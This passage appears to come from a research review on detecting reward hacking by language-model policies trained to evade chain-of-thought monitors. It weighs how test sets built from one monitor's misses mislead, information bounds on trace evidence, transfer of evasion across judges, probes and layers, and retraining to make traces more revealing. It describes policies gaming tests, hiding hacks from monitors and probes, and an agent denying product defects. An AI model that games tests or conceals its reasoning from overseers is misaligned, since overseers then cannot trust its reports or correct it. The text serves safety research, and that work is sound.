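| B's recall on the 100 that A missed | About 90% | 40% |
| Hacks that neither monitor catches | About 10 | 60 |

B is equally good overall in both columns, so its score on A's misses measures how much the two monitors' errors overlap, not B's general ability. A monitor that is worse overall can even score higher. Suppose monitor C misses 200 of the 1,000 hacks, but only 10 of these are among A's misses. C then catches 90 of the 100 hacks in the test set. If B catches 40, C beats it on this test, although B catches 100 more hacks than C overall.

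The comparison with A is also unfair. A scores zero because the researcher chose only hacks it had missed, so almost any replacement will look like an improvement. If A's misses were pure chance, even running A again would catch about 90 of the 100.

This kind of selection can mislead researchers in practice. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared how often monitors caught hacks by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and by models with additional training in character. On software tasks where the tests conflict with the instructions, monitors caught the two at different rates, but the gap largely disappeared when the researchers looked only at the 70 tasks on which every model hacked. The gap had come mostly from differences in which tasks the models hacked on, rather than from how well they hid their hacks. A collection of one monitor's misses could likewise contain too many hacks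 from a few difficult tasks.

Despite the selection argument, A's misses are useful to a developer who already runs A and is thinking of adding B, because B's results on them show how much the two monitors' errors overlap. Together the monitors catch about 990 of the 1,000 hacks if their misses are independent, but only 940 if both miss the same 60. To judge B as a replacement for A, the developer would also need to test B on the 900 hacks that A caught.

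#### Hacks outside the original sample

The example so far keeps the same 1,000 hacks, but training changes what the policy writes. Suppose B catches 90 of A's 100 misses, and five of the other ten are of one unusual type that both monitors always miss. Training against A could increase this type to 950 of the policy's next 1,000 hacks. B would then catch at most 50 of them, despite doing well on A's original misses.

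Training can also produce a type of hack or trace that was not in the original sample. In that case, the overlap between A and B on the first 1,000 hacks gives no direct information about how well B will do. Wong and colleagues observed both processes with activation probes. Their policies first exploited errors that the probe already made, then shifted their internal states to evade it.

The blind-spot view depends on whether different monitors still make different mistakes after this training. The strongest evidence against it comes from Wong and colleagues themselves, who found that judges not used in the policy's training also lost much of their accuracy. But they suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate, and the judges were reading outputs rather than reasoning. If monitors of reasoning also share blind spots, the traces would reflect a weakness of many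 current monitors and would make a much better general test.

### The other-uses view

A monitor cannot extract evidence that a trace does not contain. Anwar and colleagues express this limit mathematically. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the trace and *Y* the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether the output is a hack. Let δ be the amount of accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt. They prove that

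δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | X), measures how much the trace reveals about *Y* to someone who already knows the prompt. It is given here in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. If a trace carries 0.005 nats of information about hacking on average, the gain in accuracy is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If it carries none, the gain is zero, however many labelled examples the monitor has learned from.

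Evasion training rewards a policy for making hacks look like honest work, so its traces could end up with almost no information about which programs are hacks. The researcher would still know which ones were. On the other-uses view, it makes more sense to use that knowledge where evidence of hacking is likely to remain.

The main objection is that present monitors may be far from the limit. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's shortfall into two parts. The monitor may fail to predict the policy's output from the trace, or it may misjudge an output that it can predict correctly. They expect misjudgement to be the larger problem with current language models, which have little ability to write reasoning in a hidden code. A monitor could learn better judgement from labelled traces, so this expectation favours the hard-test view.

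It does not settle the matter, because both parts of the shortfall are measured against the best possible reader of the same trace. Neither part includes the effect of information that the policy never wrote down, since that reader lacks it too. Weak judgement could therefore explain most of the gap between a monitor and the best possible reader even if that reader would also miss most hacks.

Anwar and colleagues' theory gives some support to both sides, but their practical work fits the other-uses view more closely. They propose training the policy to write reasoning that is more informative about its output, instead of training a better monitor to read uninformative reasoning. They do not argue that evasion-trained traces are useless for monitors.

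#### Reading outputs and internal states

A reward hack in code leaves evidence in the program or the tests, where a monitor can look for it. Jiang and colleagues labelled 173,561 coding attempts according to what the agent had done to its files. They used the labels to train small classifiers that read the agent's internal states as it wrote code, and combined these with simple features of the finished files. On average, the combined monitor ranked a random cheating attempt above a random honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time. This supports the other-uses view by showing that such labels can be used to train an accurate monitor that doesn't read the reasoning text. However, the labelled attempts did not come from a policy trained to evade monitors, and Jiang and colleagues do not present the result as an argument about evasion-trained traces.

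These sources of evidence also have drawbacks. Only someone with access to a model's weights can read its internal states. A monitor that waits for the finished output may be too late to stop an agent from taking a harmful action. And a policy can learn to evade a probe, just as it can learn to evade a reasoning monitor.

A developer can reduce the last of these risks by keeping the probe out of the policy's reward. Training only against a reasoning monitor doesn't directly reward the policy for hiding from a probe, although the policy's internal states could still change as a side effect. In some cases a monitor of internal states can keep working even when it is part of the reward. When Jiang and colleagues used theirs as a strong penalty, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate as the policy changed.

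Zhou and Tao had much less success with a probe. It passed their checks before training, when they read it at the end of the policy's code. During training, they read it after an added question and answer about honesty, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. The probe therefore put almost no pressure on the policies, which hacked in 95% to 97% of attempts. The probe failed because of how it was measured, not because the policies evaded it, but the result shows that monitors that read internal states instead of text still need labels from held-out tests.

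#### Measuring repairs

Researchers can also use the labels to check whether a repair to the policy has worked. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, further training of the hiding checkpoint raised a monitor's recall on the policy's hacks from 1.4% to an average of 37.4%. The training used no feedback from a monitor, so the policy had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

A change in recall can be misleading here, for much the same reason as in the example with two monitors. The repair also made hacking less common, so the two percentages describe different sets of hacks, and the remaining hacks might have been easier to detect from the start. Labels on every attempt help because researchers can then measure undetected hacks as a share of all attempts, as well as recall on the remaining hacks.

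A more serious objection is that researchers deliberately damaged the policy before repairing it. The same method might not work on a stronger model that hides its behaviour for other reasons, and the paper leaves this open. For now, evasion-trained policies are useful for rejecting repairs that fail even in a controlled setting, but a repair that succeeds there still needs testing in other settings.

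### Four questions that divide the views

The three views are partly compatible. A developer could test a second monitor on the traces, use the same labels to train a probe and later use them to check a repair. The disagreement is mainly about how much the text of the traces can contribute, and it comes down to four questions:

1. **Does the text of such a trace still contain evidence?** If it doesn't, a perfect reasoning monitor would fail the test too, and the labels would be more useful for outputs, internal states or repairs.
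2. **Does hiding learned against one monitor work on other monitors, tasks and runs?** The blind-spot view predicts that it usually won't. If it does, the traces reveal a more general weakness.
3. **Do the traces resemble hiding that arises without evasion training?** The hard-test view needs enough similarity for a monitor's result on one to predict its result on the other.
4. **Do monitors trained on such traces detect more?** A real improvement would have to extend to hidden hacks by policies that the monitor did not learn from, without many more false alarms on honest work.

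## Does the text of such a trace still contain evidence?

The monitor that read the hiding checkpoint's traces missed almost every hack. A better monitor would help only if the traces contained evidence of hacking that this one failed to use.

### How much a reader can learn from a trace

The bound that Anwar and colleagues proved depends on the conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | X). A reader who knows the prompt *X* and how the policy usually behaves, but has not seen the trace *Z*, is somewhat uncertain about the label *Y*. The conditional mutual information is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces that uncertainty. It is zero if hacks and honest attempts at the same problem have the same mix of traces, and highest if the trace always determines the label.

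Suppose half of all attempts at a problem are hacks, and a certain phrase appears in 60% of the hack traces and 40% of the others. The traces do not differ in any other way.

1. Without the trace, the reader guesses correctly half the time.
2. Of the traces with the phrase, 60% are hacks. Of the traces without it, 60% are honest. A reader who guesses accordingly is right 60% of the time, a gain of 0.10.
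3. The uncertainty before reading is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Afterwards it is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.673 nats. The trace therefore supplies about 0.020 nats.
4. The bound permits a gain of at most √(2 × 0.020), or about 0.20.

The actual gain is half of this because the proof adds the changes in both labels' probabilities. The phrase raises the probability of a hack by 0.1 and lowers that of honest work by 0.1, a total of 0.2, but accuracy improves by only 0.1. Counting the change once gives a tighter bound of √(I/2), about 0.10 here.

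Anwar and colleagues also derive the least information that a monitor needs for a given accuracy. If hacks and honest attempts are equally common, their formula gives these values:

| Accuracy | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 nats |
| 70% | 0.082 nats |
| 90% | 0.368 nats |
| 99% | 0.637 nats |

Reaching 90% accuracy takes about 18 times as much information as reaching 60%. A monitor could reach 90% by combining about 40 phrases like the one in the example, if the phrases occurred independently. A useful monitor can therefore be built from many weak clues, and a large labelled collection would help to find them. But if the phrases tend to appear together, later ones add much less information than the first.

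Accuracy is a poor measure for a policy that usually hacks. About 86% of the hiding checkpoint's attempts were hacks. If the same phrase appeared in its traces at the same rates, the probability of a hack would be about 90% with the phrase and 81% without it. The best guess would be "hack" in both cases, so checking for the phrase would not improve accuracy. The phrase would still help a reviewer decide which attempts to check first.

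If the traces contain no evidence of whether the model hacked, a monitor that has not seen them before flags hacks and honest attempts at the same problem equally often. Its recall on that problem then equals its false-positive rate, so its g-mean² cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A fine-tuned monitor may still appear to work because it has memorised its training traces, but this advantage disappears on new ones. A monitor may also appear to work by relying on the prompt, for example by flagging every hard problem when the policy hacks mostly on hard problems. Researchers can check for reliance on the prompt by comparing the monitor with one that sees only the prompt, or by comparing attempts at the same problem, as Jiang and colleagues did.

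A monitor's verdicts can show that a set of traces contains evidence, but not that it contains none. For the hiding checkpoint, the verdicts carried about 0.0007 nats of information about the label, out of about 0.40 nats of uncertainty. Chance alone would produce about 0.0007 nats in a sample of 768 attempts. This result is for one monitor, and a different reader might have found much more evidence in the same text.

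### Why a monitor can miss evidence that is there

Anwar and colleagues use "information gap" for a monitor's errors in predicting the output from the trace, and "elicitation error" for its errors in judging that output.

In the prime-counting case, a monitor with a large information gap might expect a program that counts primes when the policy is about to store two answers. A monitor with a large elicitation error would correctly expect the stored answers but fail to class them as a hack. If *G* is the information gap and *E* the elicitation error, both in nats, then

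loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 · (G + E)).

For example, if *G* and *E* are both 0.01, the monitor could be up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best possible reader.

More data can reduce both errors, but each needs a different kind. To narrow the information gap, a developer can train the monitor on traces paired with the outputs that followed them, without labels, so that it learns what this policy tends to do after a given kind of reasoning. Labels help with the elicitation error because the monitor learns from them where hacking begins. Anwar and colleagues also suggest larger monitors, more computation for each judgement and better ways of eliciting it. A collection of traces from evasion-trained models that includes the programs and their test results could therefore help with both errors.

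#### The policy as its own reader

In principle, a policy is the best monitor of its own traces. A monitor has to predict what the policy would write next, and the policy's own probabilities are the correct prediction, so a policy monitoring itself has an information gap of zero. Anwar and colleagues use this result to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to reason in a hidden code was its own best monitor.

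To use the policy in this way, a researcher would give it the prompt and the finished trace, have it write the program 20 times, and then run the held-out tests on each version. If 18 of the 20 versions were hacks, the estimated probability of a hack after that trace would be 90%. The researcher would not ask the policy whether it had cheated, because it might answer falsely.

This procedure could also measure how much evidence a collection contains, without relying on any particular monitor. If the policy hacks about 86% of the time after every trace for a problem, the text contains no evidence of which attempts are hacks. If it nearly always hacks after some traces and nearly never after others, the text contains a lot of evidence, even if no existing monitor can find it. Hack rates have to be compared between traces, because a high rate after one trace may only reflect how often the policy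 hacks overall.

Testing the program that the policy wrote would often be a simpler way to detect reward hacking in code than reading the trace. When the label depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal judge of the output is at least as accurate as an ideal reader of the trace. Real monitors of reasoning can still do better than real monitors of outputs, because a plan may be easier to recognise in plain English than in finished code. Evasion training removes much of that advantage by discouraging the policy from stating the plan.

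#### Signs that the text itself became less informative

Anwar and colleagues estimated throughout training how much each trace revealed about the output that followed. When they trained against the monitor, this estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together. Their rank correlation was 0.93 on the coding task and 0.87 on the mathematics task (1 would mean that they always rose and fell together). This suggests that the monitor did worse at least partly because the traces contained less evidence.

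The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, since any two quantities that decline over the same training run will be strongly correlated. The estimate also covers everything about the output, not just whether it is a hack, and it falls if the policy starts writing the same program on every attempt. On the Lean task, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). The results are consistent with a partial loss of evidence, but they do not show whether any remained at the end of training.

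### Misbehaviour that needs written reasoning

One reason to expect some traces to keep their evidence is that hard tasks force a model to use its text as working memory. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when told to.

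*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) restates an argument that Emmons and other colleagues made earlier that year. If a task is hard enough, the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal its reasoning to succeed. On easy tasks, the trace may be a rationalisation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

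To measure how openly models reason by default, the team tested five reasoning models on difficult benchmarks and had another model rate only the traces that led to correct answers. It scored each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). Average legibility was at least 97% of the maximum, and average coverage was at least 95%.

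Emmons and colleagues say that these ratings cannot replace tests on models that deliberately evade monitors. The mathematics experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows why, since training against the monitor raised the coverage of the traces while the monitor caught fewer hacks. A trace can contain a thorough attempt at the stated problem but no mention of the exploit that produced the answer.

#### Necessary for the task or for the hack?

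Anwar and colleagues make this distinction precise. With *O* for the output,

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The left side is how much information the trace gives about the output. The right side splits this into the information the trace gives about the label and the information it gives about the output to someone who already knows the label. If the model cannot do the task without writing, the left side must be greater than zero, but the trace may still give no information about the label.

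Suppose a policy has to write a program that reads a complicated file format. The policy works out the format in its trace, so a reader learns a great deal about the program. The policy also hardcodes the answers for the two files used in the visible tests. This takes hardly any reasoning, and the policy need not mention it in the trace.

The necessity argument therefore applies only when the misbehaviour itself needs written steps. Results from Yong and colleagues fit this. On hidden physics tasks, their model organism's g-mean² was 0.07 below the original model's when the task needed written reasoning and 0.16 below when it did not. Most hacks in the evasion-training experiments need almost no planning, but a long sabotage campaign with several contingencies would probably need a lot.

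#### How much models can do without writing

The protection also shrinks as models become able to do more before they write anything. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured this ability with puzzles about finding a path through a network, in which the number of planning steps can be controlled precisely. The models received feedback only on their final answers. An enormous increase in scale added only a few steps. Small transformers trained from scratch discovered strategies of up to three steps, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

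These results support monitoring, but models that had learned a strategy of at most five steps could carry it out for up to eight, so discovering a strategy was harder than using it. Xu concludes that models may have to write out longer strategies or be taught them explicitly. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that a deliberately trained model could pursue a hidden objective while writing nothing that a strong monitor flagged, although the steps remained readable in its internal states.

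Recent general-purpose models can also do a lot of arithmetic without written reasoning, even with no special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 models to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. On problems with five to seven nested operations, GPT-5.2 answered 23.2% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 99.8%. The other 11 models scored between 11% and 62%. In four-digit multiplication, GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%.

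The researchers could not control how each company ran its models, so they caution against treating these scores as a ranking. They also do not claim to have shown realistic evasion of a monitor. Still, a task that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force its successor to do so. The equation experiment found the same difference between its smaller and larger policies.

In December 2025, Redwood Research estimated how long a person would need for the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without written reasoning. That time was doubling about every nine months, compared with about every five months for software tasks, where models can reason in writing. If both trends continued, by the time models could do software tasks that take a person 40 hours, they would be able to solve only mathematics problems that take a person 16 minutes if they couldn't reason in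 writing.

On this forecast, long projects will require written reasoning for some time, unless a new architecture lets models reason at length without text. But many reward hacks take less than 16 minutes of human thought to plan, so the necessity argument is more reassuring about elaborate schemes than about the simple cheating that researchers now have labels for.

### Training a policy to write more informative traces

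If the evidence is missing from a policy's traces, a developer can try training the policy to include it. The researchers behind *Monitorability Is Trainable* did this with the hiding checkpoint in October 2026. They removed the task score and the monitor's score, and used no labels. For each problem, the policy wrote a group of traces and outputs. Apart from a correction for the output's length, each trace earned

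ln [ P(output | its own trace) / average P(output | each trace in the group) ].

Suppose there are four traces, and the policy has an 80% chance of writing a particular program after that program's own trace and a 20% chance after each of the other three. The average across the four traces is 35%, so the reward is ln(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the program were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero. The policy therefore gets a higher reward when its traces make clear which program will follow. The researchers concentrated the training on the least informative traces, so that the policy could not do well by improving only traces that were already clear.

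The policy could also earn this reward by giving its traces new private meanings. To discourage that, the researchers penalised changes in the outputs that followed a given trace. They compared training with and without this penalty, using the same type of monitor and the same 192 test problems as before.

| Policy | Hacks | Fully correct | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding checkpoint | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
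| Retrained with the constraint (5 runs) | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Retrained without the constraint (3 runs) | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the constraint, recall rose and false alarms stayed rare. Across the five runs, the monitor flagged 369 hacks and 108 attempts that were not hacks, so about 77% of its flags were correct. Previously, attempts flagged by the same monitor were slightly less likely to be hacks than those it did not flag.

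Recall was higher without the constraint, but only about 23% of the alarms were correct, because the policy hacked less and the monitor flagged a fifth of the attempts that weren't hacks. The policy had also become much less useful, and more than two-thirds of its attempts were neither hacks nor correct programs. The figures varied considerably between runs, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for recall with the constraint and 8 or 9 for the false-positive rate without it.

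#### Disclosing hacks or replacing them

This training could have made traces more informative in two ways. The policy could have kept hacking and started to write about it, which the researchers call revelation. Or it could have switched to honest work with an honest trace, which they call replacement.

To find out which had happened, they had each policy write programs from two sets of traces, one from the hiding checkpoint and one from the policies retrained with the constraint. The table shows the share of programs that passed all three tests.

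| | Program by the hiding checkpoint | Program by a retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace by the hiding checkpoint | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Trace by a retrained policy | 47.6% | 48.2% |

The share of correct programs depended heavily on the source of the trace and hardly at all on which policy wrote the program. The hiding checkpoint could already write correct programs when it started from a trace that worked towards one. Retraining mainly taught the policy to write such traces more often. If the policy had mostly learned to disclose its hacks, the new traces would have led to more openly described hacks, and the share of correct programs would have risen less.

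The researchers suggest that the original monitor penalty made replacement easier. It had discouraged openly described hacks, so the policy rarely produced any that further training could reinforce, but it could still find correct solutions.

The counts also suggest that most of the undetected hacks were replaced by attempts that didn't hack, rather than becoming detectable. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%. With the same drop in hacking but the monitor's recall still at 1.4%, they would have fallen to about 26%, so better detection accounts for only the last 9 percentage points. But not all the hacks were replaced by correct programs. The share of attempts that failed the visible tests rose from about 2% to 25%.

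Retraining probably also made the traces somewhat more revealing, since the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining hacks. But the mix of hacks had changed, so a fairer comparison would use only problems on which the policy hacked both before and after retraining.

The researchers made a similar comparison with a model that acted as a customer-support agent and had learned to deny product defects described in its internal data. Its training had included documents about a monitor but no penalty from one. After retraining with the constraint, the share of defects it denied fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor's recall on the denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Recall also rose from 38.6% to 92.6% in scenarios where the model had denied a defect at least once both before and after retraining, so a change in the mix of scenarios cannot explain most of the improvement.

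This is better evidence of revelation than the coding results, but the original traces also contained more evidence to begin with. In several of the published examples, the model acknowledges internal evidence of a defect before denying it. The monitor had strict instructions to flag only a clear plan to deny a known defect, so some of its early misses may have been errors of judgement.

#### What this means for hidden intent

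Retraining a policy does not decode the traces it has already written. The traces of the hiding checkpoint's 654 undetected hacks are unchanged, and the retrained policies produced new attempts with new reasoning. When a retrained policy solves a problem honestly, its trace describes the honest solution and does not explain the earlier hack.

Even a newly disclosed hack is weak evidence about the past. It shows that the policy now describes what it is doing, but two different histories could lead to the same trace. The policy may previously have had the same plan and kept it out of the trace, or it may have hacked out of habit and later learned to describe the habit.

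The internal states from the original attempt are a better place to look for an earlier plan. Anwar and colleagues prove that an ideal monitor that reads both the text and the internal states is at least as accurate as one that reads only the text. It is more accurate only if the internal states contain further information about the label. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* applies probes to policies whose traces fool a monitor. But a probe trained on the results of held-out tests learns to predict whether the program is a hack. To detect a plan to conceal the hack, it would need training examples already known to involve such a plan.

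## Does hiding learned against one monitor work on other monitors, tasks and runs?

Even if a policy's traces still contain evidence of its hacks, a monitor trained to use that evidence may learn only that policy's habits. The hiding checkpoint learned its habits against one monitor, on one collection of programming exercises, in one training run. The hard-test view holds only if those habits also fool other monitors and appear on other tasks and in other runs.

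### What counts as transfer

Yan and Hewitt found that a held-out monitor can miss hacks even when the policy was trained without a monitor penalty. If such a monitor also misses hacks in traces from evasion-trained policies, the evasion training may not be the cause.

A fair test compares two policies, one trained with the monitor penalty and one without. Suppose the penalty lowers the target monitor's recall from 80% to 10%, a drop of 70 points. If it also lowers a held-out monitor's recall from 80% to 50%, a drop of 30 points, then a little under half of the effect has transferred. If the held-out monitor's recall is 50% on both policies, none of the effect has transferred.

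In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to be more open rather than to hide. One of their methods used a model judge to reward reasoning that described how information in the prompt had influenced the answer. When the researchers scored the trained models with other monitors on twelve tasks, the scores generally improved, so openness learned from one judge also helped other monitors. Hiding may not transfer as easily, because an innocent-looking trace only has to satisfy the monitor that sets the reward, whereas any competent monitor can use a plain statement.

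### Other tasks

A policy that hides hacks in programming exercises may have learned to leave out either a few particular statements about tests or anything that looks suspicious. Only the broader habit would carry over to a medical question or a loan application.

There is some evidence for the broader habit. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 paper by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found that a policy rewarded only for its outputs can learn to obscure its reasoning, and that this can generalise to tasks outside its training. No reasoning monitor supplied the reward, so the policy could not have learned to exploit one such monitor's mistakes. The finding favours the hard-test view, because a habit that appears on unfamiliar tasks is not specific to the training tasks. It is weaker evidence about policies penalised for what they write in their reasoning, since that more specific pressure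 could teach a narrower habit.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* reports a narrower result. When the researchers penalised particular strings in the reasoning, models replaced them with others and kept solving the task by the same method. If the penalised strings belonged to a broader class, the models also replaced members of that class that they had not seen in training. However, these new strings were closely related to the old ones, and hiding a different kind of hack on a different kind of task would require much broader generalisation.

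A policy that learned a general rule for hiding could evade monitors on more tasks, but examples from one task should also help train a monitor to catch hiding on others. Those examples would be less useful if the policy used a new way of hiding for each task.

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three quite different environments, with ten runs for each set-up:

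- In the coding environment, the policy solved medium and hard LeetCode problems and could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests.
- In the medical environment, it answered patients' questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
- In the biography environment, the reward gave extra weight to the number of facts, so the policy could profit by inventing them.

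Each policy trained in only one environment, so the experiment does not show whether evasion learned in one environment would appear in another. However, a monitor can perform worse outside the data it was trained on. In the biography environment, a probe for invented facts had a recall of 68% on its own training dataset but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during the policy's training.

Lessons about how to apply a monitor carried over better. The researchers worked these out on the coding task, then used a more capable judge, a lower alarm threshold and easier problems in the other two environments. In the biography environment, where the original judge had given no protection, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points compared with having no monitor. A developer can therefore learn something general about monitoring from one task, even if the policy's tricks are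 specific to that task.

### Other monitors

The most detailed evidence about held-out monitors comes from the same coding environment, but the policies studied wrote no reasoning, so the evidence applies to reasoning monitors only by analogy.

The analogy is imperfect. The replaced test function was part of the response, so a judge that missed the hack still had the evidence in its input. A reasoning trace can omit the hack entirely, so hiding in reasoning might transfer between monitors more readily than hiding in outputs.

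#### Patterned and random errors

To find out how much a monitor's mistakes matter, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The resulting monitors were 90%, 70% and 50% accurate, with the last no better than chance.

A real judge misses some kinds of hack more often than others, so the policy earns more by writing those kinds. If a monitor's errors are random, no kind of hack is safer than another. One hack may escape the penalty and earn a high reward, but the monitor is just as likely to flag a similar one in the next round.

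Whether hacking earns more reward than honest attempts then depends on the incentives from the start. A flagged response lost as many points as a correct program earned, and honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to spread. If hacks always pass, the earlier formula implies that hacking earns more unless the monitor flags hacks at least 65 percentage points more often than other responses.

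| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Simulated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Real judge, before training | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 64 |
| Real probe, before training | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 41 |

Wong and colleagues estimate that, with the 90% monitor, a hack gets an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt gets about 1.25. Changing style can't alter these averages, so honest work remains the better choice throughout training.

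The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at suppressing hacks and preserving the policy's ability to solve problems. The comparison with the 90% monitor is not entirely fair, because it flagged far more hacks than the real judge did. Under the real judge, hacks already earned about as much reward as honest solutions before the policy had learned any evasion.

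The simulated 70% monitor is a better comparison. It separated hacks from other responses less well than the judge and about as well as the probe, but did at least as well as both during training. The most likely reason is that the real monitors became less accurate as the policy adapted to them, which could not happen to the simulated monitor. This supports the blind-spot view but does not show whether other monitors make the same mistakes.

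#### Judges with no part in the training

Wong and colleagues tested whether hiding learned against one monitor works on others, using three runs in which the penalty came from Qwen3 235B, a much larger model acting as judge. They gave the responses to three other judges that were not used in training. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%.

Part of each fall in accuracy could come from hacks becoming more common, rather than from evasion. A judge that is better at clearing honest work than at catching hacks becomes less accurate as the share of hacks rises. If every response is a hack, its accuracy equals its recall. The researchers had measured accuracy and recall before training, on a dataset whose hacks came mainly from policies trained without a monitor. The table uses those figures to show how far accuracy could have fallen from the higher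 share of hacks alone, and treats the reported falls as percentage points from the same baseline.

| Judge | Role | Accuracy before | Recall before | Most the mix could explain | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Target | 85.7% | 67.3% | 18 points | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 87.1% | 84.2% | 3 points | 34 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5 points | 33 points |
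| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18 points | 30 points |

After allowing for the mix, the target judge lost at least 25 points, DeepSeek V4 Flash at least 31 and Kimi K2.5 at least 28. The evasion therefore seems to have carried over almost completely to DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. The result for GLM 5.1 is less clear, because the 95% confidence interval for its fall runs from 12 to 48 points and the mix alone could explain a fall of 18.

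This favours the hard-test view, because several current judges misread the same responses. But all four judges used the same instructions, which may have caused some of their shared mistakes. A held-out judge with a different prompt would be a better test.

Stronger judges may also share fewer of these mistakes. The four judges were similarly accurate on a fixed dataset before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy when the researchers trained policies against them. With the loophole closed, policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

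The judges' weaknesses also differed. An automated analysis checked 70 features of the responses and found 37 that correlated with Qwen3 235B's mistakes on hacks. Each correlation was weak, so correcting one kind of mistake would probably not have made the judge reliable. When Qwen3 235B reasoned before giving its verdict, it became more accurate at the end of training, and many of its earlier weaknesses shrank or disappeared. GLM 5.1 became less accurate when it reasoned and seemed to acquire new weaknesses. If one model's weaknesses depend on whether it reasons, a test set built from a single monitor's misses will leave out many of the mistakes that other monitors make.

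#### Monitors that read something else

The four judges all read the same text. Evasion seems to transfer less well to monitors that use other inputs, although the results are mixed.

Wong and colleagues measured how far a policy had shifted its internal states to evade a probe. They ran the same text through the trained policy and the original model, then subtracted the original model's probe score from the policy's to get what they call representation drift. If a response scores 0.60 with the original model's internal states and 0.28 with the policy's, the drift is −0.32.

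Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and the penalty came from a probe on layer 22. Probes trained on the same data for four other layers served as held-out monitors. After training, the drift was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while the scores rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. The policy had mostly learned to evade the probe that affected its reward. A probe on a distant layer could still share some of the target probe's original mistakes, because drift measures only what changed inside the policy.

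*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports a direct test on policies that did write reasoning and had learned to hide their hacks from a reasoning monitor. Linear probes on the policies' internal states during the reasoning still had high recall. Besides the basic programming problems, the paper used the Largest Island task, where a policy could earn reward only by hacking.

High recall is encouraging, but a useful probe must also avoid flagging honest attempts, which is hard to show on a task where only hacks earn reward. If the result holds up, a policy that learns to evade a reasoning monitor does not automatically learn to evade probes of its internal states. Its traces would then be a poor test of probes in general, but their labels would still be useful for building probes, as the other-uses view suggests.

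A policy trained against probes may be harder to catch in this way. Zhou and Tao cite Gupta and Jenner (2025) and McGuinness and colleagues (2025) as evidence that such a policy can learn to evade probes while keeping the behaviour, and that this evasion can generalise to unseen probes. Training against output monitors can also affect reasoning monitors. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that whenever a policy earned more task reward while looking less suspicious to an output monitor, it also looked less suspicious to a reasoning monitor.

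These experiments do not show whether hiding learned against one reasoning monitor also works on a second monitor that reads the same text, which is the case that matters most for using the traces. In their coding, mathematics and Lean runs, Anwar and colleagues measured detection with the same monitor the policy was trained to evade. Yan and colleagues tested OwlSight on less explicit reasoning, but they produced it by rewriting existing traces, so no policy had adapted to a monitor. The obvious next experiment is to run several reasoning monitors, with different models and prompts, on the same set of traces from a policy trained to evade one monitor, and on traces from a policy trained without the penalty.

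### Other runs

A training run's random seed determines details such as the order of the problems. If the way a policy learns to hide depends heavily on these details, even a large collection of traces from one run is a small sample of the ways policies hide.

#### A probe fitted to earlier runs

Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to responses from the original model and from three runs that had learned to hack without a monitor. In testing, it caught 92.1% of hacks and classified 93.5% of responses correctly. They then used the probe as a penalty in three runs that repeated the seeds behind its training data and in seven runs with new seeds.

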